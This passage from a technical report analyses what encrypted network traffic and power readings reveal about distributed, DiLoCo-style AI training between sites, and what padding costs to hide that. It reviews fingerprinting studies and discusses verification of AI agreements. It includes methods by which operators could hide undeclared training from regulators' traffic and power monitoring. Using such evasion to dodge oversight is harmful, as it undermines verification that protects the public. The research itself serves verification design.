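As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, could exchange gradients once a day on physical media. A full 16-bit exchange in the running example fits on one portable drive. But each site would train alone for 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the updates would be out of date by the drive's travel time.

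## What experiments have inferred from encrypted training traffic

Several research groups have measured training traffic, without reading its contents, to work out which machines are training together, how long a step takes and what kind of model they are training. Most of these experiments gave the observer a much clearer view than a tap on a tunnel between two sites would.

### Rebuilding training jobs from flow records

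Cloud platform operators can often see which machines a customer has rented, but not which jobs run there or how the customer has divided the model between the chips. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) recovered this information on a production platform to find out why jobs were running slowly.

The platform's switches copy parts of the packets to a monitoring server, which compiles flow records. A record contains a flow's source and destination addresses, start time, duration and size, and the switches it passed through. None of this comes from the contents of the packets, so encrypting only the contents would not have stopped the method. It works in five steps:

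1. The system puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group, because chips from different jobs do not communicate. The switches cannot see traffic between chips in the same machine, so one job at first appears as several groups. The system then merges the groups that occupy exactly the same machines, which it can look up because the operator knows where every chip is.
2. For each pair of chips, it measures the gaps between one flow and the next. The gaps are short within a training step and long between steps. A statistical technique called change-point detection finds the places where the pattern breaks and marks them as step boundaries.
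3. It counts the different flow sizes that each pair produces within a step. In pipeline parallelism, where chips hold different layers and pass on intermediate results, a pair sends flows of one size. Data-parallel exchanges are larger and split into flows of several sizes.
4. It corrects mistakes with a simple rule. If chip A shares a data-parallel exchange with B, and B shares one with C, then A and C must belong to the same exchange.
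5. It takes the end of each data-parallel exchange as the end of a step and treats the gaps between flows as computing time. This gives a timeline for every chip.

In an invented example, the gaps between a pair's flows are 2, 3, 2, 900, 3 and 2 milliseconds. The 900-millisecond gap marks the start of a new step.

From one minute of records, the system found 19 jobs among 2,880 chips, and the researchers checked these jobs with the users who ran them. On five further jobs with 1,024 chips each, it correctly identified the type of parallelism for every pair, also from one minute of records. Without the correction in step 4, it was right for 96% of the pairs with one minute of records and 99.6% with ten. The researchers compared the timeline with detailed software logs for one job of 1,024 chips and found an error of less than 0.3%.

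These results are strong for large language model jobs, but the observer had the advantage of separate records for every flow and a map of the machines. On an IPsec tunnel between two sites, an outsider sees a single pair of addresses. Step 1 would put everything into one group, and step 3 would have no flow sizes to count. The long gaps in step 2 might still be visible if other traffic did not fill them. Jiang and colleagues also knew they were looking at training jobs, and they did not test whether the method could distinguish training from other traffic.

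### Estimating a model's size from its traffic

Measurements confirm that the volume of data-parallel traffic depends mainly on model size. In *Network Traffic Characteristics of Machine Learning Frameworks Under the Microscope*, Zerwas, Aykurt and colleagues (2021) captured the traffic of four servers in more than 75 training runs. They trained four image models of between 14 and 171 megabytes, varying the software, the batch size and how the servers were connected.

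The correlation between model size and the data sent per step was 0.97. Each additional megabyte of model added 5.7 megabytes of traffic across the four servers. The ring factor from the bandwidth section gives a similar figure of 6 megabytes, because each server in a ring of four sends 1.5 times the size of the update. An observer who knows the number of servers could therefore estimate the model's size from the traffic.

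The inference worked because the runs sent uncompressed gradients. Gradient compression would have made a large model look like a smaller one.

Batch size had no significant effect on the volume of traffic per step, but larger batches lengthened the pauses between exchanges. Synchronous training produced the usual bursts and pauses, while asynchronous training traffic had much less structure. An observer would therefore have more trouble finding the rhythm of asynchronous training, but could still infer something about the model from the total volume.

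### Recognising models in federated learning

Like DiLoCo, federated learning repeats a cycle of local training and exchange, but the exchange is usually between small devices and a central server. Since 2025, researchers at George Mason University and their collaborators have tried to identify the type of model from this cycle. Their experiments covered convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which mostly process images, and recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process sequences such as sensor readings. The latest experiment added transformers, the type behind today's large language models.

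*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) simulated the server and all the devices on one PC and recorded the packets that passed between them. It then trained three standard classifiers to tell CNNs from RNNs using the packet sizes, directions and timing in each recording. One classifier reached 100% accuracy and the other two reached 95.7%.

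The test contained only 23 recordings, so an accuracy of 95.7% means one mistake. Even the perfect score is weak evidence, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 88% would get all 23 right about one time in 20. The classifiers were trained on only 16 recordings, and Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that the classifiers probably overfitted. Some recordings included web browsing, but none captured traffic sent over a real network.

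In a follow-up experiment with real devices, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) connected a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook to a server over Wi-Fi. An observer at the Wi-Fi access point could sort the encrypted traffic by device because each device kept a fixed hardware address. The experiment used several well-known CNNs, various RNNs and eight datasets.

FLARE's results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and have a maximum of 1. FLARE scored 0.99 for CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs when every model type in the test had also appeared in training. When the test included unfamiliar types, the scores fell to about 0.91 and 0.88. In that harder test, a classifier that used only overall statistics, such as packets per second and average packet size, did about as well as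 the full system. This result is relevant to tunnels because an observer can still calculate such statistics from tunneled traffic but can no longer examine one device's packets separately.

The observer needed several minutes of traffic. Scores improved as the recording grew from one minute to four, stayed level until about seven minutes, and then declined, partly because longer recordings averaged out the distinctive moments.

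An attacker could also use the inferred model type to slow training. In tests, an attacker who correctly recognised a CNN and cut one device's bandwidth by two thirds delayed training by 109%. When the attacker mistook the CNN for an RNN, the delay was only 0.1%.

Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, placed the observer outside the network. In a 5G mobile network, a base station regularly announces which device may send or receive next and how much data it may transfer. These announcements are unencrypted, so anyone nearby with a suitable radio can collect them. The observer sees only the amount, direction and time of each transfer, not the packets themselves. The network also changes the devices' temporary identifiers, but in a ten-minute test the researchers correctly matched all eight identifiers to three devices.

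In FLINT, Shuvo and colleagues point out that the type of model affects the timing of the traffic as well as its volume, because the amount of computation determines how long the device is silent between download and upload. Two models of similar size can therefore produce traffic with different timing. From five minutes of announcements, FLINT reached an average F1 score of 0.93 across CNNs, RNNs and transformers. A classifier that used only the rhythm and regularity of the rounds reached 0.91. Padding the updates to a fixed size offered little protection, since FLINT still identified about 80% of the padded samples.

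Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues tried to identify what a device was doing at each moment in *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*. They used one small Nvidia computer as a server and two as clients. Their classifier distinguished training from ordinary use of a finished model with 100% accuracy. It also recognised the phases of a training round (download, local training, upload and evaluation) with 95.9% accuracy. Most of its errors were confusions between download and evaluation.

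The classifier may have achieved its perfect score by recognising a particular model rather than a general difference between training and use. The models in training were a CNN for classifying images and an RNN for recognising human activity, while the finished model was a separate object detector. Running the same model in both modes would have shown which difference the classifier had learned.

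### Few candidates and small models

In the federated learning experiments, the observer chose between two or three broad types of model. Nearly all large language models are transformers, so an observer would learn almost nothing about a large training run from a correct answer. Finer distinctions are harder to make. In FLARE, Shuvo and colleagues found clear groups for CNNs and RNNs, but different CNNs were much more difficult to tell apart.

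It is also uncertain whether the classifiers recognised the models themselves. In the PC and Wi-Fi experiments, the CNNs trained on images and the RNNs on sequences. Images and sensor readings take different amounts of time to process, so the classifiers may partly have recognised the type of data. Training both types of model on the same data would test whether the classifiers can tell the models apart without that difference.

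Most real traffic is also unrelated to training, so a useful method has to filter it out. FLINT did this badly. The researchers set it to reject samples it classified with low confidence, but it rejected only 11% of the unfamiliar samples and assigned the other 89% to one of its three types. Suppose an observer checks 100 recordings, and 10 of them contain a model that FLINT can identify. With the researchers' settings, FLINT would accept about 9 of those 10 and 80 of the other 90, so only about one in ten accepted recordings would contain such a model.

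The models were tiny compared with language models. ResNet-18, one of the CNNs in FLARE, has about 11 million parameters, so an update at 32 bits per value is roughly 45 megabytes. One uncompressed exchange in the running example is more than 20,000 times as large. Larger exchanges are easier to notice, so the results would not necessarily be worse for a larger model. But the classifiers were trained on labelled recordings of very similar jobs on the same devices, and an outsider is unlikely to have such recordings of a frontier developer's runs.

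### Layer sizes from packets and power readings

An attack from 2024 recovered much more about each model, but the attacker had far more access. In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang trained 20 models, mostly for recognising images, on three desktop computers connected by a 1 Gbps network. Their attacker could see the size of every packet and run a program on one of the training computers to read the processor's power use up to 20,000 times per second.

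The training software sent its updates one layer at a time, with a series of empty packets between layers. The attacker could calculate the size of each layer by adding up the packets between these empty ones. The power readings showed when the processor moved from one layer to the next and whether a layer was convolutional or fully connected (each unit receives every input).

The best classifier identified the type of layer correctly in 97.7% of cases. Size estimates had an average error of 70% for blocks of parameters under 500 bytes, but only 1.5% for blocks between 500 bytes and about 50 megabytes. For AlexNet, an early image model with eight layers, the attack found the right number of filters in all five convolutional layers but estimated 121 units instead of 100 in the last layer.

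The attack cannot recover the model's parameters. It also works only when each layer passes its output solely to the next, which excludes transformers because they have connections that skip layers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that noisy traffic can hide the patterns the attack relies on, especially on wide-area networks. An observer outside the data centre would also lack power readings.

### Encrypted traffic between real sites

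*Heimdallr* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had the most realistic distances of any of the experiments, but it studied traffic between network controllers, not AI training. These controllers are programs, running at several sites, that tell the network's switches where to send traffic. They constantly exchange short messages to check that the others are working and to agree on the state of the network. Like training, this produces a regular pattern that encryption does not remove.

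The researchers connected three university networks and one company network, an average of 170 kilometres apart. They mixed 3.3 million packets of controller traffic with 53.9 million other packets, including video streams, email and recordings from an internet backbone. They also added traffic from other distributed systems that send messages at regular intervals, which made the task harder.

The system found the controller traffic with an F1 score of 0.96 when the observer could watch several sites, and between 0.92 and 0.93 when the observer could watch only one. It was less accurate at identifying individual protocols, scoring 0.81, 0.82 and 0.91 on the three tested. The training and test data came from the same network, so the system might do worse on other networks.

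This is better evidence than the federated learning studies provide that an observer can find a regular pattern among a lot of other traffic. However, the system first sorted packets by source and destination address, and it also used port numbers, which distinguish the programs on a machine, to identify protocols. Seo and colleagues assume that the sites encrypt their traffic with MACsec or IPsec. An observer of an IPsec tunnel between two gateways could not sort the packets this way.

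### What survives in a single tunnel

If a tunnel carries two training jobs, one sending a burst every 7 seconds and the other every 10, the gaps between bursts in the combined traffic vary from 1 to 7 seconds, and the pattern repeats only every 70 seconds. A method that uses only these gaps, as LLMPrism does, could miss both rhythms, although a more careful analysis of repeating frequencies might recover them. The observer loses much less information if the tunnel carries one large job and little else.

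FLINT came closest to reproducing the view of someone observing a tunnel between two sites, because its observer saw one stream per device, without addresses or ports. But the experiment did not mix a device's training traffic with the device's other traffic, and such mixing is the main difficulty in a busy tunnel.

None of the studies reviewed here tested DiLoCo-style traffic on a wide-area link. The federated learning experiments used a similar cycle of local training and exchange, but with small models and short distances. Jiang and colleagues studied large language model jobs inside a data centre. The timing would also differ, because plain DiLoCo in the running example exchanges data about every 17 minutes, and most five-minute recordings would contain no exchange.

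The last column of the following table is therefore a judgement based on the information that each method used. It assumes an IPsec tunnel that carries all the traffic between two sites:

| Study | What it inferred | What the observer could see | In one merged tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Which chips share a job | Addresses of all chips, map of the machines | Lost |
| Jiang and colleagues | Type of parallelism | Size of every flow between two chips | Lost |
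| Jiang and colleagues | Step boundaries and timelines | Timing of every flow | Boundaries may survive if exchanges stand out; timelines for each chip are lost |
| Zerwas and colleagues | Link between model size and volume | All traffic at each server | May survive if the observer can subtract other traffic and knows the compression |
| Shuvo and Hossain | CNN or RNN | Packets on one PC, with some web browsing | Doubtful, since the test was very small |
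| Shuvo and colleagues, FLARE | CNN or RNN | Encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, sorted by device | May survive if training dominates the link |
| Shuvo and colleagues, FLINT | CNN, RNN or transformer | Amount, direction and time of each device's transfers | May survive if training dominates the link; many false alarms on unfamiliar traffic |
| Oyaniyi and colleagues | Phases of a training round | Traffic of two clients on a local network | Periods of sending and silence may survive |
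| Dai and colleagues | Size and type of each layer | Size of every packet, power use of the processor | Lost |
| Seo and colleagues | Controller traffic and its protocols | Packets sorted by address and port | Lost in the form they tested |

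## What low-communication training reveals to traffic analysis

Few experiments have examined DiLoCo traffic between sites, so an observer of one merged tunnel would have to calculate most of what they could learn. The observer measures the volume, timing and direction of the traffic and applies the bandwidth formulas in reverse. Several different training runs usually fit the same measurements.

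### DiLoCo traffic in a small test

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two machines with two GPUs each while they trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training produced a continuous flow of about 2 gigabytes per second. With DiLoCo at H = 500, the link was idle apart from occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second, and total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Answering users' text requests took about 10 kilobytes per second, so an alarm set at 1 megabyte per second easily caught the DiLoCo run.

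Conditions were favourable for traffic analysis because the researchers read the traffic counters on the machines themselves and the link carried nothing else. However, their monitor sampled only every 15 seconds, so the rapid bursts of ordinary training appeared as a flat line. The samples could show that training was under way, but not how long a step took.

A spike of 0.2 gigabytes per second amounts to 3 gigabytes if averaged over 15 seconds, and to 60 gigabytes if averaged over five minutes. An observer therefore has to add up all the data in a burst to estimate the size of a model.

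### From the traffic back to the training run

In the running example, plain DiLoCo sends 1 terabyte in each direction within 20 seconds and then sends nothing for 1,000 seconds. If the tunnel carries little else, an observer can draw the conclusions below. "Calculated" means the inference follows from how the method works, not from an experiment.

| Visible feature | What it implies | In the running example | Basis |
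|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way bursts with long silences | Probably DiLoCo-style training | 20 s of traffic, 1,000 s of silence | Pattern measured in the two-machine test |
| Volume of a burst in one direction | N × b | 8 terabits | Calculated |
| Silence between bursts | H × t | 1,000 s | Calculated |
| Endpoints | At least this many sites | Two gateways | Calculated |
| A late burst | Length of a stall | A five-minute stall delays the burst by five minutes | Calculated |
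| A large one-way transfer | A site has rejoined or is new; size of the full state | 5 TB | Calculated |
| First and last burst | Length of the run | 90 days, about 7,600 rounds | Calculated |

The tunnel's endpoints identify only the two sites it connects. If two more sites took part over other links, each site would send 1.5 times the size of the update, and a 1-terabyte burst would match a model with 333 billion parameters instead of 500 billion. With NoLoCo, which doubles the volume of each exchange, the same burst would match a model with 250 billion parameters.

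Stalls take a long time to detect from traffic. If a site fails five minutes into a round, the link is already idle, so the observer notices nothing until almost 12 minutes later, when the next burst fails to arrive. In data-parallel training, the traffic would stop within one step.

### Many runs fit the same burst

A 1-terabyte burst is consistent with a model of 250 billion parameters at 32 bits each, 500 billion at 16, 1 trillion at 8, or 2 trillion at 4. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, it would be consistent with about 37 trillion parameters, which an observer could probably dismiss as too large.

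The interval is just as ambiguous. It fits H = 500 with 2-second steps, H = 100 with 10-second steps, H = 30 with 33-second steps, and H = 24 with 42-second steps. All four values of H come from published DiLoCo experiments. Pairing each with each of the first four model sizes leaves 16 possible runs.

An observer could use an electricity meter to separate H from t. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the rhythm of training steps in a facility's power use. The chips within a site still work in sync under DiLoCo, so this rhythm should remain. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false alarm rate, using a meter that took at least two samples per second. If the meter showed a 10-second rhythm, the observer could calculate that H is 100.

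Knowing the number of chips helps with the size of the model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard formula for training compute, C = 6ND, where D is the number of tokens. Suppose the two sites have 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips between them, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of that speed. Over 90 days they perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. For an ordinary model, in which every parameter is active for every token, the candidates would be:

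| Parameters | Bits per value | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 32 | 40 trillion | 160 |
| 500 billion | 16 | 20 trillion | 40 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 10 trillion | 10 |
| 2 trillion | 4 | 5 trillion | 2.5 |

Training uses compute most efficiently at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and developers often use more tokens than that to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so the two larger models are unlikely. Exchanging values at 32 bits is wasteful when 16 or 4 bits work as well, which leaves 500 billion parameters as the best guess.

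But the guess depends on the model's design. If the model is a mixture of experts that uses a twentieth of its parameters at a time, the same chips could process 20 times as many tokens, which would be 400 trillion for the model with 500 billion parameters and 100 trillion for the one with 2 trillion parameters. According to Rahman, even tens of trillions of unique tokens are more than developers have collected from the open web. The largest model would then be the least implausible, because it would process the fewest tokens. The observer cannot tell from the size of the bursts whether the model is a mixture of experts.

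### What a recovery transfer adds

A recovery transfer can reveal both the parameter count and the precision of the ordinary exchanges, because the copied state has a different number of bytes per parameter. At the running example's 10 bytes per parameter, the state takes 5 terabytes for a model with 500 billion parameters, 10 terabytes for 1 trillion, and 20 terabytes for 2 trillion. An observer who sees a 5-terabyte transfer between 1-terabyte bursts could therefore infer that the model has 500 billion parameters and that the exchanges use 16 bits per parameter.

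This works less well if the observer doesn't know how the developer stores the optimizer state. A 6-terabyte transfer could hold 500 billion parameters at 12 bytes each, or 1 trillion at 6 bytes each if all three numbers per parameter are stored at 16 bits. In the second case, the ordinary exchanges would use 8 bits per parameter.

The direction of the transfer shows which site received the copy. It doesn't prove that the site had failed, since a new site also receives a copy when it joins. Loading a finished model onto a site also produces one large flow in one direction, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out.

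With Decoupled DiLoCo, a recovery transfer may be the first sign of a failure visible in network traffic. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a failed site's syncer shard keeps running and gives that site's contribution a weight of zero. If the shard is beside the site, it can keep exchanging data over the wide-area link while all the site's AI chips are idle. Only a failure that also stops the shard or the link would interrupt this traffic.

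### Steady fragments hide almost everything

If the sites spread each fragment's transfer evenly over a whole step, the running example produces a constant 8 gigabits per second (Gbps). The observer sees neither bursts nor intervals and can calculate only the average rate, R = N × b / (H × t). These very different runs would all produce the same flow:

| Parameters | Bits per value | H | Step time |
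|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 16 | 100 | 1 s |
| 500 billion | 16 | 100 | 10 s |
| 500 billion | 4 | 25 | 10 s |
| 2 trillion | 4 | 100 | 10 s |
| 2 trillion | 16 | 100 | 40 s |

The largest of these models is 40 times the size of the smallest. An observer who learned the step time from a power meter could rule out the first and last rows, but not the other three. They would still need to know H and the number of bits per value to calculate the model's size.

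Fragments sent at full link speed are much more revealing. In the running example, each 10-gigabyte fragment takes 0.2 seconds on the 400 Gbps link, and the next one follows 10 seconds later. An observer can infer the step time from this pattern, but not from plain DiLoCo's traffic.

Streaming DiLoCo can also expose the step time when its fragment exchanges are several steps apart. With 36 fragments, H = 100 and exchanges spaced as evenly as possible, each gap between exchanges is two or three steps long, which here means 20 or 30 seconds. The observer could infer from these gaps that a step probably takes 10 seconds.

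To find N × b, the observer also has to recognise where a round begins and add up all of its fragments. The oversized embedding fragment in Google's models would mark each round, but this marker may disappear in larger models. If the model in the running example has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and uses 16,384 numbers for each, its embedding table contains 4.2 billion parameters, slightly less than the average fragment of 5 billion. The remaining differences between fragments would repeat in the same order every round, but other traffic in the tunnel could easily obscure them.

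### Irregular timing gives only partial protection

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer's grace window can last up to a full step, so exchanges do not happen at exact intervals. An observer can still estimate the average interval by timing many exchanges. If each one is about a second early or late around a regular rhythm, a series of 100 gives the average to within a few hundredths of a second. The irregularity makes the exchanges harder to find among other traffic, but it does little to hide the step time once the observer has found them.

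The status messages that each site sends after every step could reveal the same rhythm if they cross the wide-area link. In a merged tunnel, these small messages would be hidden among gigabytes of other data, but an observer who can separate the flows could use them to time each site's steps.

Asynchronous methods that send the whole model at once reveal the size of the update, as plain DiLoCo does, but each site sends updates at its own interval. If site A sends an update every 1,000 seconds and site B every 1,250, and both use the same number of inner steps (H), then A is 25% faster. The comparison fails if the developer adjusts H to match each site's speed.

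The scheduler that Twelftree and colleagues built makes intervals vary much more, from 128 to 512 steps. An observer who knew these limits could still estimate the time per step by dividing the shortest interval by 128. For example, a shortest interval of 1,280 seconds would mean 10 seconds per step. The timing of the bursts may also reveal when the company's service is quiet.

### How the methods compare

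The next table assumes that training dominates the tunnel and that the link is fast enough for each method. All the inferences are calculated:

| Method | From the volume | From the timing | Compared with data-parallel training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | N × b | t | – |
| Plain DiLoCo | N × b | H × t | Hides the step time; stalls show later |
| Streaming DiLoCo, full speed | Fragment size; N × b if a round is recognisable | t | May hide N × b |
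| Decoupled DiLoCo, full speed | Fragment size; N × b if a round is recognisable | t, after averaging | May hide N × b and site failures |
| Fragments or LACCO, spread evenly | R | Almost nothing | Hides both N × b and t |
| Asynchronous local SGD, HALoS | N × b | Interval of each site or region | Hides the step time; may show relative speeds |
| NoLoCo | 2 × N × b | H × t | Hides the step time |
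| DiLoCo with Twelftree and colleagues' scheduler | N × b | A range from 128 × t to 512 × t | Blurs the step time; may show quiet periods |

### A thin flow among other traffic

Whether training traffic stands out depends on how much backup, data replication and user request traffic passes through the same tunnel.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a group of 72 GPUs answering text requests needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. Data-parallel training of a 671-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps needs roughly 100,000 times as much. That ratio is for one group per site, and it falls as groups are added, because traffic from users' requests grows with the number of groups while the training exchange between two sites does not, as long as the step time stays the same.

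Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives higher estimates for users' requests. For a fully used group of 72 GPUs, it allows 5 to 6 megabytes per second for incoming text, including overhead, and 30 to 60 when many requests contain images. The company produced these estimates with an AI research tool and had not yet built the system.

A site with 10,000 GPUs has about 139 such groups. If all of them served users through the tunnel, their traffic would compare with the running example as follows. These are calculated averages in one direction:

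| Traffic | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Data-parallel training, 16 bits | 800 Gbps |
| Requests with many images, Lucid Computing's estimate | 33 to 67 Gbps |
| A 5 TB training checkpoint copied to the other site every hour | 11 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, 16 bits | 8 Gbps |
| Text requests, Lucid Computing's estimate | 5.6 to 6.7 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits | 2 Gbps |
| Text requests, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate | 1.6 Gbps |
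| SparseLoCo | 0.11 Gbps |

Data-parallel training generates more than ten times as much traffic as everything else, while DiLoCo generates about as much as ordinary traffic. In practice, most users' requests would probably reach a site over different connections from the training traffic, which would leave the training traffic more exposed.

Bursts can be easy to see even when average traffic is low. Plain DiLoCo with 4-bit values averages only 2 Gbps, but it fills the 400 Gbps link for five seconds in every round. Even SparseLoCo's 14 gigabytes would raise a one-second average by about 110 Gbps if the site sent them at full speed. An observer who measured only five-minute averages could easily miss these bursts.

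A slower transfer can still be visible if it repeats regularly. Suppose the other traffic fluctuates by 10 Gbps, and the sites send each 4-bit fragment at 4 Gbps during the first half of every 10-second step. The fluctuations would hide a single fragment, but the observer can cut the recording into 10-second pieces and average them. If the fluctuations are random and unrelated to the training, averaging 100 pieces, or about 17 minutes of traffic, reduces them to about 1 Gbps. The 4 Gbps difference between the two halves of the step would then be visible. The observer has to find the right interval first, and irregular exchanges would blur the result.

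The observer can also look for traffic that increases in both directions at once. When two sites exchange updates directly, both send the same volume at about the same time. A backup, by contrast, flows mostly one way, and requests and responses are rarely the same size.

A perfectly steady flow has no rhythm to find, so an observer can look only for the rise in total traffic when training starts and the fall when it ends. In a tunnel that normally carries 50 Gbps, a run at 8 Gbps adds 16%, a run at 2 Gbps adds 4%, and SparseLoCo adds 0.2%. The SparseLoCo increase would be very hard to distinguish from a change in the backup schedule.

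### Confidentiality for the developer

A developer may not want a competitor to know the size of an unreleased model, how long its training took or how often the chips failed. Data-parallel training exposes the most, because an observer with a clear view of the link can measure both the update size and the step time. Plain DiLoCo hides the step time but reveals the update size, and its bursts are easy to recognise. Sending small fragments at a steady rate reveals much less, even without padding.

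The dates of the run are harder to hide. If training produces most of the traffic on a link, an observer can see when the run begins and ends, whichever training method the developer uses. A competitor might then guess when a new model is due, but the traffic may have stopped because the developer moved the run to another site or ended it because it was going badly.

### A weaker signal for verification

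The same properties make undeclared training harder for a government or treaty organisation to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) discusses developers who avoid regulation by dividing a run between several cloud providers. Providers might notice the volume of data and the addresses at the other end, but each sees only part of the run, so detection would be difficult unless they shared information. Participants in INTELLECT-1, a training run over the internet, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, so a five-minute recording at a random time would have had about a 13% chance of catching the start of an exchange.

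Rahman considers traffic monitoring a weak way to detect distributed training and prefers chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that exempting small data centres would make verification much easier, but that developers may be able to combine several of them for a large run.

The size of the problem depends on how well low-communication training works over ordinary connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Many monitoring proposals rely on this gap. The gap matters less for a company with large data centres and private fibre, which can use the same methods without relying on slow connections.

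Inspectors can learn more if the operator has to cooperate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting the traffic between groups of chips to a level that is enough to serve users. Under their limit of 1 megabyte per second, one uncompressed exchange in the running example would take 11.6 days. SparseLoCo's compression would cut that to less than four hours, so better compression weakens the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that future methods might make training possible below the limit.

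Lucid Computing proposes a looser limit of 1 Gbps for each group of 72 GPUs, together with random routing of requests. It estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model under these rules would take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long, partly because no group could hold a full copy of the model. The company expects the rules to be less effective at preventing the training of models smaller than today's frontier models.

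*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a timestamp and a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator later has to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. This approach does not depend on recognising a traffic pattern, so even low-bandwidth training traffic would need an explanation, as long as the device covers every connection.

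Power measurements could also detect training that produces little network traffic. Kimpson and colleagues simulated operators who tried to hide the rhythm of their training steps. The most effective strategy was to vary the amount of work per step widely, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, power monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training tests, this strategy required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

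## What it costs to hide the pattern with padding

With constant-rate padding, an observer can measure only the rate that the operator chose, even during a pause or after the run has ended. The operator pays for this in bandwidth:

overhead = padded rate / average rate of the real traffic

An overhead of 1 means the link carries no dummy data, and an overhead of 50 means it carries 49 dummy bits for every real bit.

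Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculations for the running example, in which two sites exchange 1 terabyte per 1,000-second round over a 400 Gbps link.

### Bursts cost more than volume

| Method | Real average | Padded rate | Overhead | Dummy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DiLoCo, 16 bits | 8 Gbps | 400 Gbps | 50 | 392 Gbps |
| Plain DiLoCo, 4 bits | 2 Gbps | 400 Gbps | 200 | 398 Gbps |
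| Steady fragments, 16 bits | 8 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 1.25 | 2 Gbps |
| Steady fragments, 4 bits | 2 Gbps | 2.5 Gbps | 1.25 | 0.5 Gbps |
| Data-parallel, 16 bits | 800 Gbps | 1,200 Gbps | 1.5 | 400 Gbps |

To hide plain DiLoCo's bursts without slowing them, the operator has to pad traffic to the link's full capacity at all times. Fragments sent steadily can be hidden by constant traffic at little more than their own rate. The table adds a quarter to that rate to cover packet headers and small variations in step time.

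Padding adds relatively little overhead to data-parallel training because the real traffic already nearly fills the tunnel. The sites can exchange gradients only while the chips are computing them, which takes about two thirds of each step, so the tunnel has to be 1.5 times as fast as the average traffic rate. But the dummy data alone comes to 400 Gbps, 50 times the real traffic of 16-bit DiLoCo.

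Overhead can also be misleading when the operator compresses the exchanges. Going from 16 to 4 bits raises plain DiLoCo's overhead from 50 to 200, even though the tunnel costs the same. The operator benefits from compression only by choosing a slower tunnel. At 100 Gbps, a 4-bit exchange takes the same 20 seconds as a 16-bit exchange at 400 Gbps, and the overhead is 50 again.

### Why slowing a blocking exchange is expensive

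A slower tunnel needs less dummy data, but in plain DiLoCo the sites stop training until the exchange is complete. Every extra second of transfer is a second in which all the chips are idle:

| Tunnel rate | Exchange time | Time spent computing | Total time for 90 days of computing | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gbps | 1,000 s | 50% | 180 days | 2 |
| 40 Gbps | 200 s | 83% | 108 days | 6 |
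| 152 Gbps | 53 s | 95% | 95 days | 20 |
| 400 Gbps | 20 s | 98% | 92 days | 51 |

The last row gives 51 instead of 50 because it counts the pause, which lowers the real average slightly.

Even at 8 Gbps, half of the padded traffic is dummy data. The tunnel carries real data only while the sites wait, so if they compute for a share U of the time, the padded traffic is 1 / (1 − U) times the real traffic. When U is 95%, the ratio is 20 for a model of any size. A faster link shortens the wait but also increases the dummy data sent while the sites compute.

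Overlap removes this limit because training continues during the transfer, but the transfer still has a deadline. With Decoupled DiLoCo's overlap of two steps, or 20 seconds, a 10-gigabyte fragment takes 10 seconds at 8 Gbps, which leaves 10 seconds to reach the quorum, wait through the grace window and merge. At 10 Gbps, the transfer takes 8 seconds and leaves 12, so slower sites have more time to join the update.

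In a footnote, Douillard and colleagues mention an extreme version of Streaming DiLoCo that would constantly send randomly chosen parameters. This would keep traffic even with hardly any padding, but they did not test it.

### Unequal fragments

To make every fragment the same size, the operator has to pad them all to the size of the largest. In the earlier one-billion-parameter example, the embedding fragment is 400 megabytes and the other 23 are about 70 megabytes each. With all 24 padded to 400 megabytes, the link carries 9.6 gigabytes per round for 2 gigabytes of real data, or 4.8 times as much traffic as without padding.

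A constant-rate tunnel can do better by taking longer to send the large fragment. At the average rate of 83 megabytes per step, the embedding fragment would need almost five steps, which is too long for a two-step overlap. To deliver it in two steps, the tunnel has to carry 200 megabytes per step, or 2.4 times the average. This overhead is higher once the operator leaves time for merging.

Splitting the embedding table would bring the overhead close to 1. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, models trained with split tensors performed about as well as those trained with the other strategies. An operator who wants to hide the traffic therefore has more reason to accept the more complicated code than Google's researchers did.

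For the remaining tensors, the 4/3 guarantee of Google's sorting method also limits the padded size to at most a third more than the best division of whole tensors would give. In the running example, the embedding table would probably be too small to cause a problem.

### Recovery transfers

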